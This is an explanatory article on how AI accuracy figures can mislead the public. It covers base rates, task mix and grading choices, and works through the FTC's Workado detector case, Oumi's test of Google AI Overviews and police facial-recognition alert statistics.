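# Communicating AI reliability to the public without misleading accuracy figures

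## What an accuracy figure measures

The accuracy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of test cases in which a grader judged its output correct. If a chatbot answers 455 of 500 test questions correctly, its accuracy is 91%. Developers put these figures in product announcements, evaluators use them to rank systems, and journalists repeat them, often as the only measurement given. Many of the figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems are tested on the same tasks.

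Strictly, the 91% measures how this system did on these 500 questions, with these settings and this marking method. Whether it also describes what happens when somebody uses the system depends on choices that the percentage doesn't show.

### How evaluators produce the number

Suppose an electricity supplier wants to know how good its customer-service chatbot is. A tester collects 500 questions, asks the chatbot each one, marks each answer right or wrong, and divides the number of right answers by 500. The tester has to make a decision at every step of this procedure.

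The tester could copy the questions from last month's customer messages, write new ones, or use a public benchmark. More questions about opening hours will raise the score and more about disputed bills will probably lower it, even if the chatbot stays the same. The tester also has to decide which of two kinds of accuracy to report. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the margin must include the effect of chance on which 500 questions were chosen. The number of cases can also mislead, since 10,000 heartbeats may come from 20 people. *Advancing Biosensing Through Artificial Intelligence*,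 a review of AI in diagnostic sensors, points out that repeated heartbeats from one patient are not equivalent to independent patients.

An accuracy figure also depends on the system's version and settings, which can matter far more than an outsider would guess. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model, the same 1,319 mathematics problems several times and changed only the maximum length of its responses. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At the eight-token limit, the software cut off every response, almost always before the model reached an answer.

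Nobody would believe the 0.08%, but the score at 256 tokens is more worrying. That score was 51.55%, which looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model, although the limit had cut off 59.2% of the responses. Verma also showed the model the same five worked examples in five different orders before a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions, and the scores ran from 35.8% to 69.8%. Five orders are too few to tell how large this effect usually is, but a tester who tried only one would have had no reason to suspect that the order affected the score.

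An accuracy figure also depends on how many tries the tester allows and how the results are combined, because AI systems often give different answers to the same question. Suppose the chatbot has a 60% chance of getting any question right on each try, and the tries are independent. Scored on single tries, it gets about 60%. If the tester allows three tries and counts a question as right when at least two of them are, the score is about 65%. If one success in three is enough, it is about 94%. All three are legitimate measurements of different things. The last may suit a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures, but it would badly mislead a customer who asks once. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language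 Models* (2026) to document how they combined attempts.

The marking method can change an accuracy figure, even though marking looks like the most mechanical step. When the answer is a number, a short program usually searches the response for the final number and compares it with the answer key. Verma marked the same set of responses with three such programs and got scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The program that gave the lowest score had sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

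Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because an evaluator can either let the model write out its answer or take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared the two methods on the same benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% in writing, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% in writing. Gemma-4 therefore leads by 27 points under the first method and trails by 40 under the second, and no fixed correction could convert scores from one method to the other.

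Most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct string to search for, so someone has to read and grade the answers, and increasingly another AI model does this. How well this works seems to vary. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), independent graders, at least one of them another AI model, agreed with the original AI grades on 89–94% of a sample of 100 answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that the grader's accuracy depended strongly on the answer key. When an AI model marked answers to school-level physics questions, its average error was about 0.11 of the full mark if it was given the correct solution, 0.19 if it was given no solution, and 0.36 if it was given a false one. The grader largely followed the key, so mistakes in the key make the accuracy figure wrong too.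 The International Network advises evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

An accuracy figure depends on what the tester counts as correct. The tester has to decide, for example, whether an answer is right if it names the correct tariff but the wrong start date, and whether "I don't know" (an abstention) counts as an error or is left out of the total. Experts in the same field can disagree about what is correct. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. An American definition requires at least six consecutive abnormal beats, while a European one requires at least three. A program that learned the American definition will miss many cases when a tester marks it by the European one, even though it is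 doing what its makers trained it to do.

Accuracy scores still have value, because careful evaluators can find test settings that give stable results. Once Verma's answer limit was long enough, quadrupling it changed the score by less than a tenth of a point, and three sound ways of running a multiple-choice test gave results within two points of each other. But readers can't tell from a percentage whether the evaluator looked for such settings. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), rankings of systems can also vary with the task sample, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and the judge.

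### The four outcomes of a yes/no detector

Many AI systems answer a single yes/no question, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or whether a scan shows a tumour. Either answer, yes or no, can be right or wrong, and accuracy counts the correct yeses and correct noes together.

Take an invented program that checks 1,000 insurance claims for fraud. Ten of the claims are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
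|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the claim | 8 (correct alerts) | 99 (false alarms) | 107 |
| Program does not flag it | 2 (misses) | 891 (correctly passed) | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The program is right about 8 + 891 = 899 claims, so its accuracy is 89.9%. Three other numbers come out of the same table:

- The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
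- Sensitivity is the share of real instances that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the thing sought that the detector wrongly flags: 99 of 990, or 10%.

Accuracy is a weighted average of how the program does on the two kinds of claim, and the base rate sets the weights:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

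Suppose 1% of insurance claims are fraudulent, and a program catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and correctly clears 90% of the honest ones. Its accuracy is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.899, with honest claims carrying 99% of the weight. If engineers improved the program until it caught every fraud, its accuracy would rise from 89.9% to 90.1%, a change most readers would dismiss.

A program that never flags anything would be wrong about the 10 frauds and right about the 990 honest claims, so it would be 99% accurate. That is nine points higher than the working program, although its sensitivity is zero. The same problem affects any detector that looks for something rare, because when 1% of cases are positive, always answering "no" is 99% accurate.

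Isaksen and colleagues illustrate this with a "Blind Cardiologist", who has to screen people for an irregular heart rhythm without seeing their heart tracings. Knowing that about 2% of the population has the condition, the cardiologist picks 2% of people at random and is 96.1% accurate. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an earlier case, an experimental programme of tornado forecasts in the United States. The programme's author reported in 1884 that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct, but that count included all the forecasts of no tornado, and criticism followed within six months.

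Specialists have proposed replacements such as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's success rate on positive cases and its success rate on negative ones. On the insurance claims, the working program scores 85% and the one that never flags anything scores 50%, so this measure at least ranks them correctly. *Common performance metrics in AI*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, prefers balanced accuracy to plain accuracy when one class is much more common than the other, but warns that it can still make a poor detector look good when the condition is rare. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure the share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value, so it can be fairly high even when most of a detector's alerts are wrong.

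### Accuracy and reliability

Engineers distinguish accuracy from reliability, although the two mean much the same in everyday speech. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". An accuracy score from one afternoon's test does not measure performance over time, and it often reflects only the conditions of the test.

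An accuracy figure doesn't show whether errors are predictable. Suppose two assistants each process the same 100 types of order every day, and both are 90% accurate. The first always fails on the ten with foreign addresses, so staff can send those to a person and leave the rest alone. The second fails on a different ten every day, so staff have to check all 100 or accept that ten customers will get the wrong thing and nobody will know which.

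AI models can have about the same average accuracy on two tests but answer less consistently on one of them. NIST found this when it compared two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. In one set, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and their results varied more from question to question. They were more likely in the other set to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

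*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Consistency is whether the system gives materially the same result when someone repeats the task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes in the wording or the surrounding software. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in the paper's sense, is a limit on how much harm the failures do. An accuracy score doesn't measure that harm, because it counts a badly formatted table and a deleted database as one error each.

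The evidence so far suggests that these improve only in part as accuracy does. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, and found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The newest models were better at stating how confident they should be and broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and the overall score depends on how one weights the parts, as the researchers acknowledge. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023), an earlier study of more than 500 image-classification models, reports a similar result. It found that accuracy on familiar data, resistance to altered data, and the match between confidence and correctness were largely independent of one another.

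### Different readers, different questions

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a draft guide to benchmark testing, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Patients, voters and journalists also read the results, usually after someone has reduced them to one percentage.

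A buyer wants to know whether the system will work on the company's own documents and how much checking it will need. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who worked on the reliability study, notes that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews but too low for a system that acts alone. Whether a product is worth buying can therefore depend on which department will use it.

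Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, looked at feedback from 44 users of an online calculator that estimates the chance of having a baby after fertility treatment. The patients among them most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them, given some personal circumstance that the calculator did not include. An average over thousands of other people does not answer that question. They also built a simple heart-disease model with an accuracy of 92%, and observed that accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, although a missed case is worse for the patient.

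A voter deciding whether a government office should use a detector on benefit claims may care most about how many honest people it will flag as fraudulent. A journalist may want to know whether this year's system is better than last year's, which requires running the same test on both under the same conditions.

The main problem with a single accuracy figure is that people can't answer all of these questions from it. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for such evaluations, told GovCIO Media & Research that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). In the insurance example, the insurer wants to know what share of frauds the program catches, which is 8 of 10. An honest customer wants to know how likely the program is to flag an honest claim, which is 99 of 990. The investigator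 who checks the alerts wants to know how many are real frauds, which is 8 of 107. Each fraction has a different denominator, and none of them matches the 89.9% accuracy, which is calculated over all 1,000 claims.

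## When the test questions differ from the questions people ask

In the insurance example, accuracy was a weighted average over honest and fraudulent claims. The same arithmetic works for any number of task types:

overall accuracy = sum over all task types of (share of that type × accuracy on that type)

The task mix is the share of each kind of task in a test or in actual use.

### One chatbot, two accuracy figures

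Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot is right on 99% of questions about opening hours, 90% about tariffs and 60% about disputed bills. One tester uses customers' questions from an ordinary week, and another uses questions from the week after a price rise, when half of all messages are about disputed bills.

| Question type | Chatbot's accuracy | Share in an ordinary week | Share after the price rise |
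|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 99% | 80% | 20% |
| Tariffs | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| Disputed bills | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **95.7%** | **76.8%** |

For the ordinary week the sum is 0.80 × 99 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 95.7. For the week after the price rise it is 0.20 × 99 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.50 × 60 = 76.8. Both testers properly tested the same chatbot. A customer with a disputed bill has a 60% chance of a right answer in either week, far below both overall figures.

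The mix of questions can also affect which of two systems looks better. Suppose a rival chatbot scores 96% on opening hours, 90% on tariffs and 80% on disputed bills. Its overall score is 94.3% in the ordinary week, 1.4 points below the first chatbot's, and 86.2% after the price rise, 9.4 points above it.

The formula helps only if the test questions within each type are about as hard as the real ones. If the tester's questions about disputed bills all involved simple misread meters, the 60% would be too high for the disputes customers actually have, and adjusting the shares would not fix that.

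### A text detector advertised as 98% accurate

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI program had written a text. Its website advertised 98% accuracy, and in some places 98.3%. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, took action against the company over these accuracy claims.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor trained the model behind the tool. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' own test on academic text.

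Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company told them that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. The FTC alleged that none of this material was in the training data and that Workado had never tested the tool on it. The test used only academic text, which probably made up very little of what customers submitted.

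The students had also tested their model on non-academic text, and the results were public. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it detected 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The 53.2% is a sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that the model identified. But when the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and a senior official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human-written texts. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written ones. The comparison is fairer for one use that Workado promoted, in which marketers checked whether anyone would notice that their copy was AI-written. All the texts are then AI-written, so accuracy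 and sensitivity are the same.

Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. After a public comment period, the FTC voted 3–0 for a final order in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. The order contains no fine for the old advertisements, but each future violation can cost Workado up to $53,088.

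One clause of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), as proposed in April, addresses the task mix. It requires Workado to keep a record of why the test data suit the product's expected uses, including why their distribution is appropriate. Customers may never see that record. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also described a duty to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim, but the agency's summary of the final order doesn't list this duty.

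### Google's AI Overviews on a benchmark

Workado's figure came from the wrong kind of text altogether. A score is harder to interpret when the test questions resemble some of the questions people ask. That was the problem with a widely reported test of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results.

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often the summaries in Google's AI Overviews were correct, and published the results in April 2026 (reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*). Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

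The searches were the questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. Webb (2026) described the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software typed each question into Google, retried if no summary appeared, took a screenshot and collected the passages the summary cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the summary with the benchmark's answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi analysed only the searches for which the software found every cited passage. With Gemini 3 that left 1,609 summaries, so the 91% figure is based on little more than a third of the benchmark.

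Oumi found that many correct answers were hard to check. Of the 1,609 summaries, 630 (39%) were correct and the cited passages supported every claim, while 842 (52%) were correct but made at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support. The second group makes up about 57% of the correct answers. An unsupported claim can still be true, and Webb acknowledges that Google's system may have used text it did not cite.

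The Times also reported that the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Webb gives the same two percentages as shares of all answers to the questions that Oumi could compare across both versions. As shares of the correct answers, they become roughly 42% and 60%. The share rises on either measure, but the comparison covers only 158 questions.

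*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports Google's objections that one AI had graded another, that the benchmark was old and full of errors, and that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

The complaint about grading seems weak for the 91% figure, because comparing a short fact with an answer key is one of the easier tasks for an AI grader. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, read 300 graded answers and disagreed with ChatGPT's grade on two. Judging whether a web page supports a claim is harder, and Webb gives numbers for only one hand check of HallOumi, which covered 25 summaries.

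The complaint about errors in the benchmark carries more weight when the system being tested is accurate. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because reputable sources gave different dates. Google researchers later cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing duplicates and reconciling conflicting sources. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that the score of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely moved, from 55.1% to 55.6%. Webb cites similar comparisons in Oumi's defence. But that model failed about 45 questions in a hundred and Google's summaries failed about nine, so three faulty questions could account for a much larger share of the summaries' errors. If the summaries gave the true answer to every faulty question and were marked wrong each time, a third of their counted errors would be correct answers.

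Google's best objection is that the test questions differ from what people search for. OpenAI's question writers had to write questions with a single answer that would never change and was known by the end of 2023. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The writers also saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

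This kind of screening can lower a score substantially. Imagine that writers draft 1,000 questions and throw out the 800 that the older models all get right. A newer model would have answered 980 of the original 1,000 correctly, but its 20 mistakes are all among the 200 questions that remain, so it scores 90% on the finished benchmark instead of 98%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* made the same point about SimpleQA, and added that the benchmark's designers had meant it for models without internet access. A search engine has an obvious advantage on such a test.

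The choice of questions may also have made Google look more accurate than it is, because SimpleQA leaves out kinds of questions that could well be harder. The Times article opens with a data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered that there were no credible reports of his death, in a summary directly above a news story about it. Hogan died in 2025, so SimpleQA could not have included the question. It also has no requests for medical advice or questions that need a paragraph-long answer. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's objection was "somewhat valid", but also that outside tests like this one are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest.

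The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than either score alone. Oumi tested both on the same benchmark, so different questions probably don't explain much of the rise from 85% to 91%. The rise is decent evidence that the summaries became more accurate on obscure facts.

### From an error rate to billions of errors

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and the Times combined this number with Oumi's result to report tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Other outlets gave more exact figures. TechSpot wrote that users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of 225 billion a year. Over a year, TechSpot's figure would come to more than twice Chandler's.

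| | Searches a year | Share showing a summary | Error rate | Errors a year | Errors an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 5 trillion | 100% (implied) | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Chandler | 5 trillion | 50% (assumed) | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of searches assumed to show a summary. TechSpot's total is right only if every search shows one, and Ortiz pointed out that some don't. Chandler explicitly assumed that half do. The rest is rounding, since TechSpot used "one in 10" and Chandler used 9%.

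Both totals also assume that the error rate on SimpleQA applies to everything people look up. Suppose one summary in twenty answers a question like those in SimpleQA, and 9% of these are wrong. If Google gets 2% of the other summaries wrong, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.35%. If it gets 15% of them wrong, the overall rate is 14.7%. On Chandler's assumption about how many searches show a summary, these rates would mean 59 billion and 368 billion errors a year. Oumi's result is compatible with both.

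It isn't clear what counts as one error. Oumi marked a summary as correct if it contained the correct answer to the question, but the summaries contained about three claims each, and nobody checked whether the other claims were true.

The Times was still right that there are a lot of errors. Even if only half of searches showed a summary and only 1% of those summaries were wrong, Google would publish 25 billion wrong summaries a year. But that total mostly reflects how much people use Google, and it barely helps someone with one question decide whether to believe the answer. The Decoder also noted that the study did not examine whether people would have been better informed by ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too.

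Another number in the same coverage had a similar problem. In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without the search engine. Chandler described this as incorrect information in "28% of queries", which a reader could easily take to mean Google searches, though Chandler added that the model does better with search.

### Question sets chosen to be hard

OpenAI had a good reason to look for questions that its models got wrong. If every system scores 99% on a test, the test can't show which is better or whether next year's model is an improvement, and Wei and colleagues wrote that older sets of factual questions had become too easy in this way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had earlier given results on nine sets of factual questions that OpenAI designed to draw wrong answers from its models, and GPT-4 beat the previous model on them by 19 percentage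 points.

A failure rate on questions chosen because AI models tend to get them wrong is misleading when reported as the failure rate of AI in general. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, gave wrong answers to 60.8% of the SimpleQA questions. The headline "GPT-4o is wrong 61% of the time" would have been misleading, because OpenAI had collected the questions by looking for ones that closely related models failed.

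In September 2026, Cawley (2026) reported on a study of shopping advice under the title "AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time". Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, ran the study. It asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about laptops, mattresses, sunscreen and other goods, each five times, and collected 8,794 responses.

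*Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, instead describes the 86% as the share of questions that produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning that answers contradicted each other on some easily checked detail. One wrong answer among many right ones can create a conflict. If eight assistants are each right 78% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least one of them will be wrong on 86% of questions.

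The same study contains a figure much closer to ordinary accuracy, and it doesn't support the headline that the assistants are wrong 86% of the time. Of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listed price. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300, which is a good reason to check the price before buying a laptop.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. Questions that compared two products led to conflicts 97% of the time, and plain factual questions 75%. If the study had only these two types, an overall rate of 86% would mean they were equally common, and a set with fewer comparisons would have given a lower rate. Neither Cawley nor The News International explains how Product.ai chose its 220 questions, so readers can't tell whether comparisons are as common in shoppers' questions as they were in the test.

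In a smaller study, fewer than half of the conflicts between AI assistants' answers were clearly the assistants' errors. BeSeenByAI, a company that helps businesses appear in AI answers, picked 136 company websites because they showed no price, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how much each brand cost. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that about 78.5% of the responses named a price anyway. The assistants gave different numbers for 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible, and the researchers checked all 38 of these disagreements by hand. In ten, an assistant had the wrong number for the right company, and in six it had found a different business with the same name. Seventeen came from comparing different plans or billing periods, four involved practically the same price, and one was the researchers'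 own mistake.

BeSeenByAI sells services related to the problem it studied, and it ran the test only once. But it said it had chosen difficult sites, and it also tested 50 pages with visible prices for comparison. The assistants disagreed roughly one-sixth as often on those pages.

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported that eight AI search tools had together answered more than 60% of its queries incorrectly. Its researchers had given each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article among its first three results, rather than looking for hard ones. But tracing a quotation to its source is a single, rather unusual task, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the tools fail across everything people use them for.

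### Bringing the test closer to real use

The obvious remedy is to test a system on a random sample of the questions people ask it. The electricity supplier can do this fairly easily, because it has last month's messages and employs people who know the right answers. Outsiders testing a public chatbot or search engine usually can't. Sap told Ortiz that the danger from wrong health answers is hard to study "unless you know what queries people put into Google". Google knows, but it has good reasons not to publish people's searches, which reveal their illnesses and debts. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, argued in the same article that companies at this scale should pay for independent audits. He also noted that Google disputes Oumi's figures without publishing comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own.

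Some testers use existing datasets of search queries. These make the subjects of the test questions realistic, though people may word a question to a chatbot quite differently from a search.

Real queries can also be used in a test only if they have an answer that someone can check, and many don't. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) started from a dataset of 307,706 search queries. The researchers kept the queries for which the dataset held a passage with the answer, then narrowed those to factual yes-or-no questions that the evidence could settle. This left 12,165 queries, about 4% of the original, and the ones people care most about may be among those removed.

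If testers can't sample real use but know roughly how common each type of task is, they can measure accuracy on each type separately and reweight the results by the real shares. BeSeenByAI's results allow a rough example, with disagreements in place of accuracy. The assistants disagreed on 39.2% of the sites without prices and about 6.5% of those with them. In a separate audit of 1,101 pricing pages, the company found that 32.8% had no price that an automated reader could see. Weighted by these shares, the disagreement rate is 0.328 × 39.2 + 0.672 × 6.5, or about 17%. This calculation assumes that the sites in the test are typical of the pages in the audit. It also weights pages by how common they are, whereas a shopper would want to know how often people ask about them.

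Reweighting can't correct for a type of task that is missing from the test. No choice of weights would have turned the detector's score on research abstracts into a score on marketing copy. The share of each type of question also changes over time, sometimes because of the system itself. If customers find the supplier's chatbot useful and start bringing it billing disputes, the mix might move from 80/15/5 to 60/25/15. Its overall accuracy would then fall from 95.7% to 90.9%, and a manager watching only that number would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had got worse.

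Evaluators can avoid choosing the weights by publishing accuracy for each type of task, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's nine sets of factual questions. A customer with a disputed bill could then look up the 60%. But evaluators have no agreed list of types. The Chinese search study started with an existing list of topics but had to split "General" into "Society" and "Finance", rename another category and add a new one. If two developers draw up their own lists, nobody will be able to compare their tables line by line. A broad category can also hide the differences in accuracy that the table was meant to show, since "billing" might cover both requests for a copy of last month's bill and disputes over a year of faulty meter readings.

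## How rare events change the meaning of an alert

A person who uses a detector usually sees one alert at a time and has to decide whether to believe it. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right, helps with this decision. It was only about 7% for the insurance program.

### From counts to a formula

Suppose a detector of AI-written text has a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 2%. Two universities each run 10,000 essays through it. AI wrote half the essays at one university and 2% at the other.

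| | Half AI-written | 2% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags (98% of these) | 4,900 | 196 |
| Human-written essays | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags (2% of these) | 100 | 196 |
| All flags | 5,000 | 392 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **98%** | **50%** |

The detector is 98% accurate at both universities, but the second has so many human-written essays that 2% of them produce as many flags as 98% of the AI-written ones. A lecturer who takes "98% accurate" to mean that a flagged essay is 98% likely to be AI-written would be right at the first university but wrong at the second, where half of the flagged students would be innocent.

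The same calculation for any detector is known as Bayes' formula:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For the second university this is (0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.5.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 98 ÷ 2 = 49, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written. When 2% of essays are AI-written, the odds before the flag are 1 to 49, so the flag makes them even.

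For rare events, reducing the false positive rate therefore helps much more than raising the sensitivity. If engineers raised the detector's sensitivity to 100%, the share of correct flags at the second university would rise from 50% to 50.5%. To raise that share to 98%, they would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.04%, or one in 2,450 human-written essays.

All this assumes that the two rates hold for the essays in question, but a rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another, as happened with Workado's detector.

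### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition looks for something much rarer than an AI-written essay. A camera films passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If two faces are similar enough, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. Almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist, so even a small false positive rate can produce many false alarms. IT Brief Australia reports an example from the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, in which a rate of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms among 100,000 people at a transport hub.

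London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the scans led to 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces and 0.48% of the alerts. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that were correct, was therefore about 99.5%. That is remarkably high when only about one face in 1,500 led to a correct alert.

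The British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations on 11 February 2026. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported that they had scanned over 330,000 faces by June and had one alert, which was false. By the end of September, the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). One false alert in 500,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%, slightly better than the Met's, but the only reported alert was wrong.

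Other official figures allow a wider comparison. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has one row for each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. A few rows don't add up, so totals from it are approximate. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a trial that ended on 31 October 2026. The Essex Police figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

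| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as share of faces | False alerts as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2024–25 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Met, January–October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
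| British Transport Police, February–September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

False alerts as a share of faces vary by a factor of about three, while false alerts as a share of all alerts range from under half a percent to 100%. The one alert at the stations is far too few to estimate a rate, and the next ten there might all be right. Still, nobody could have learned from "0.0002%" that the trial had found no one, and a camera that never raised an alert would have scored better, at 0%.

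The difference comes from the number of correct alerts. If the stations had produced correct alerts at the Met's rate, 500,000 faces would have led to about 330. The threshold alone doesn't explain the gap. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes the British Transport Police as saying they had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy", but the force's FAQ gives the trial's threshold as 0.64, the same as the Met used throughout 2026.

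The watchlists probably explain part of it. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) gives a typical size of several hundred to a few thousand entries, compared with about 17,000 to 18,700 in most of the Met's 2026 deployments. The trial also covers only people the railway force is looking for. Yet Essex Police got 60 correct alerts from fewer faces, with lists that held 1,322 people in total. The published results don't show whether hardly anyone on the station lists walked past the cameras or the system missed them.

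### A low rate with the wrong denominator

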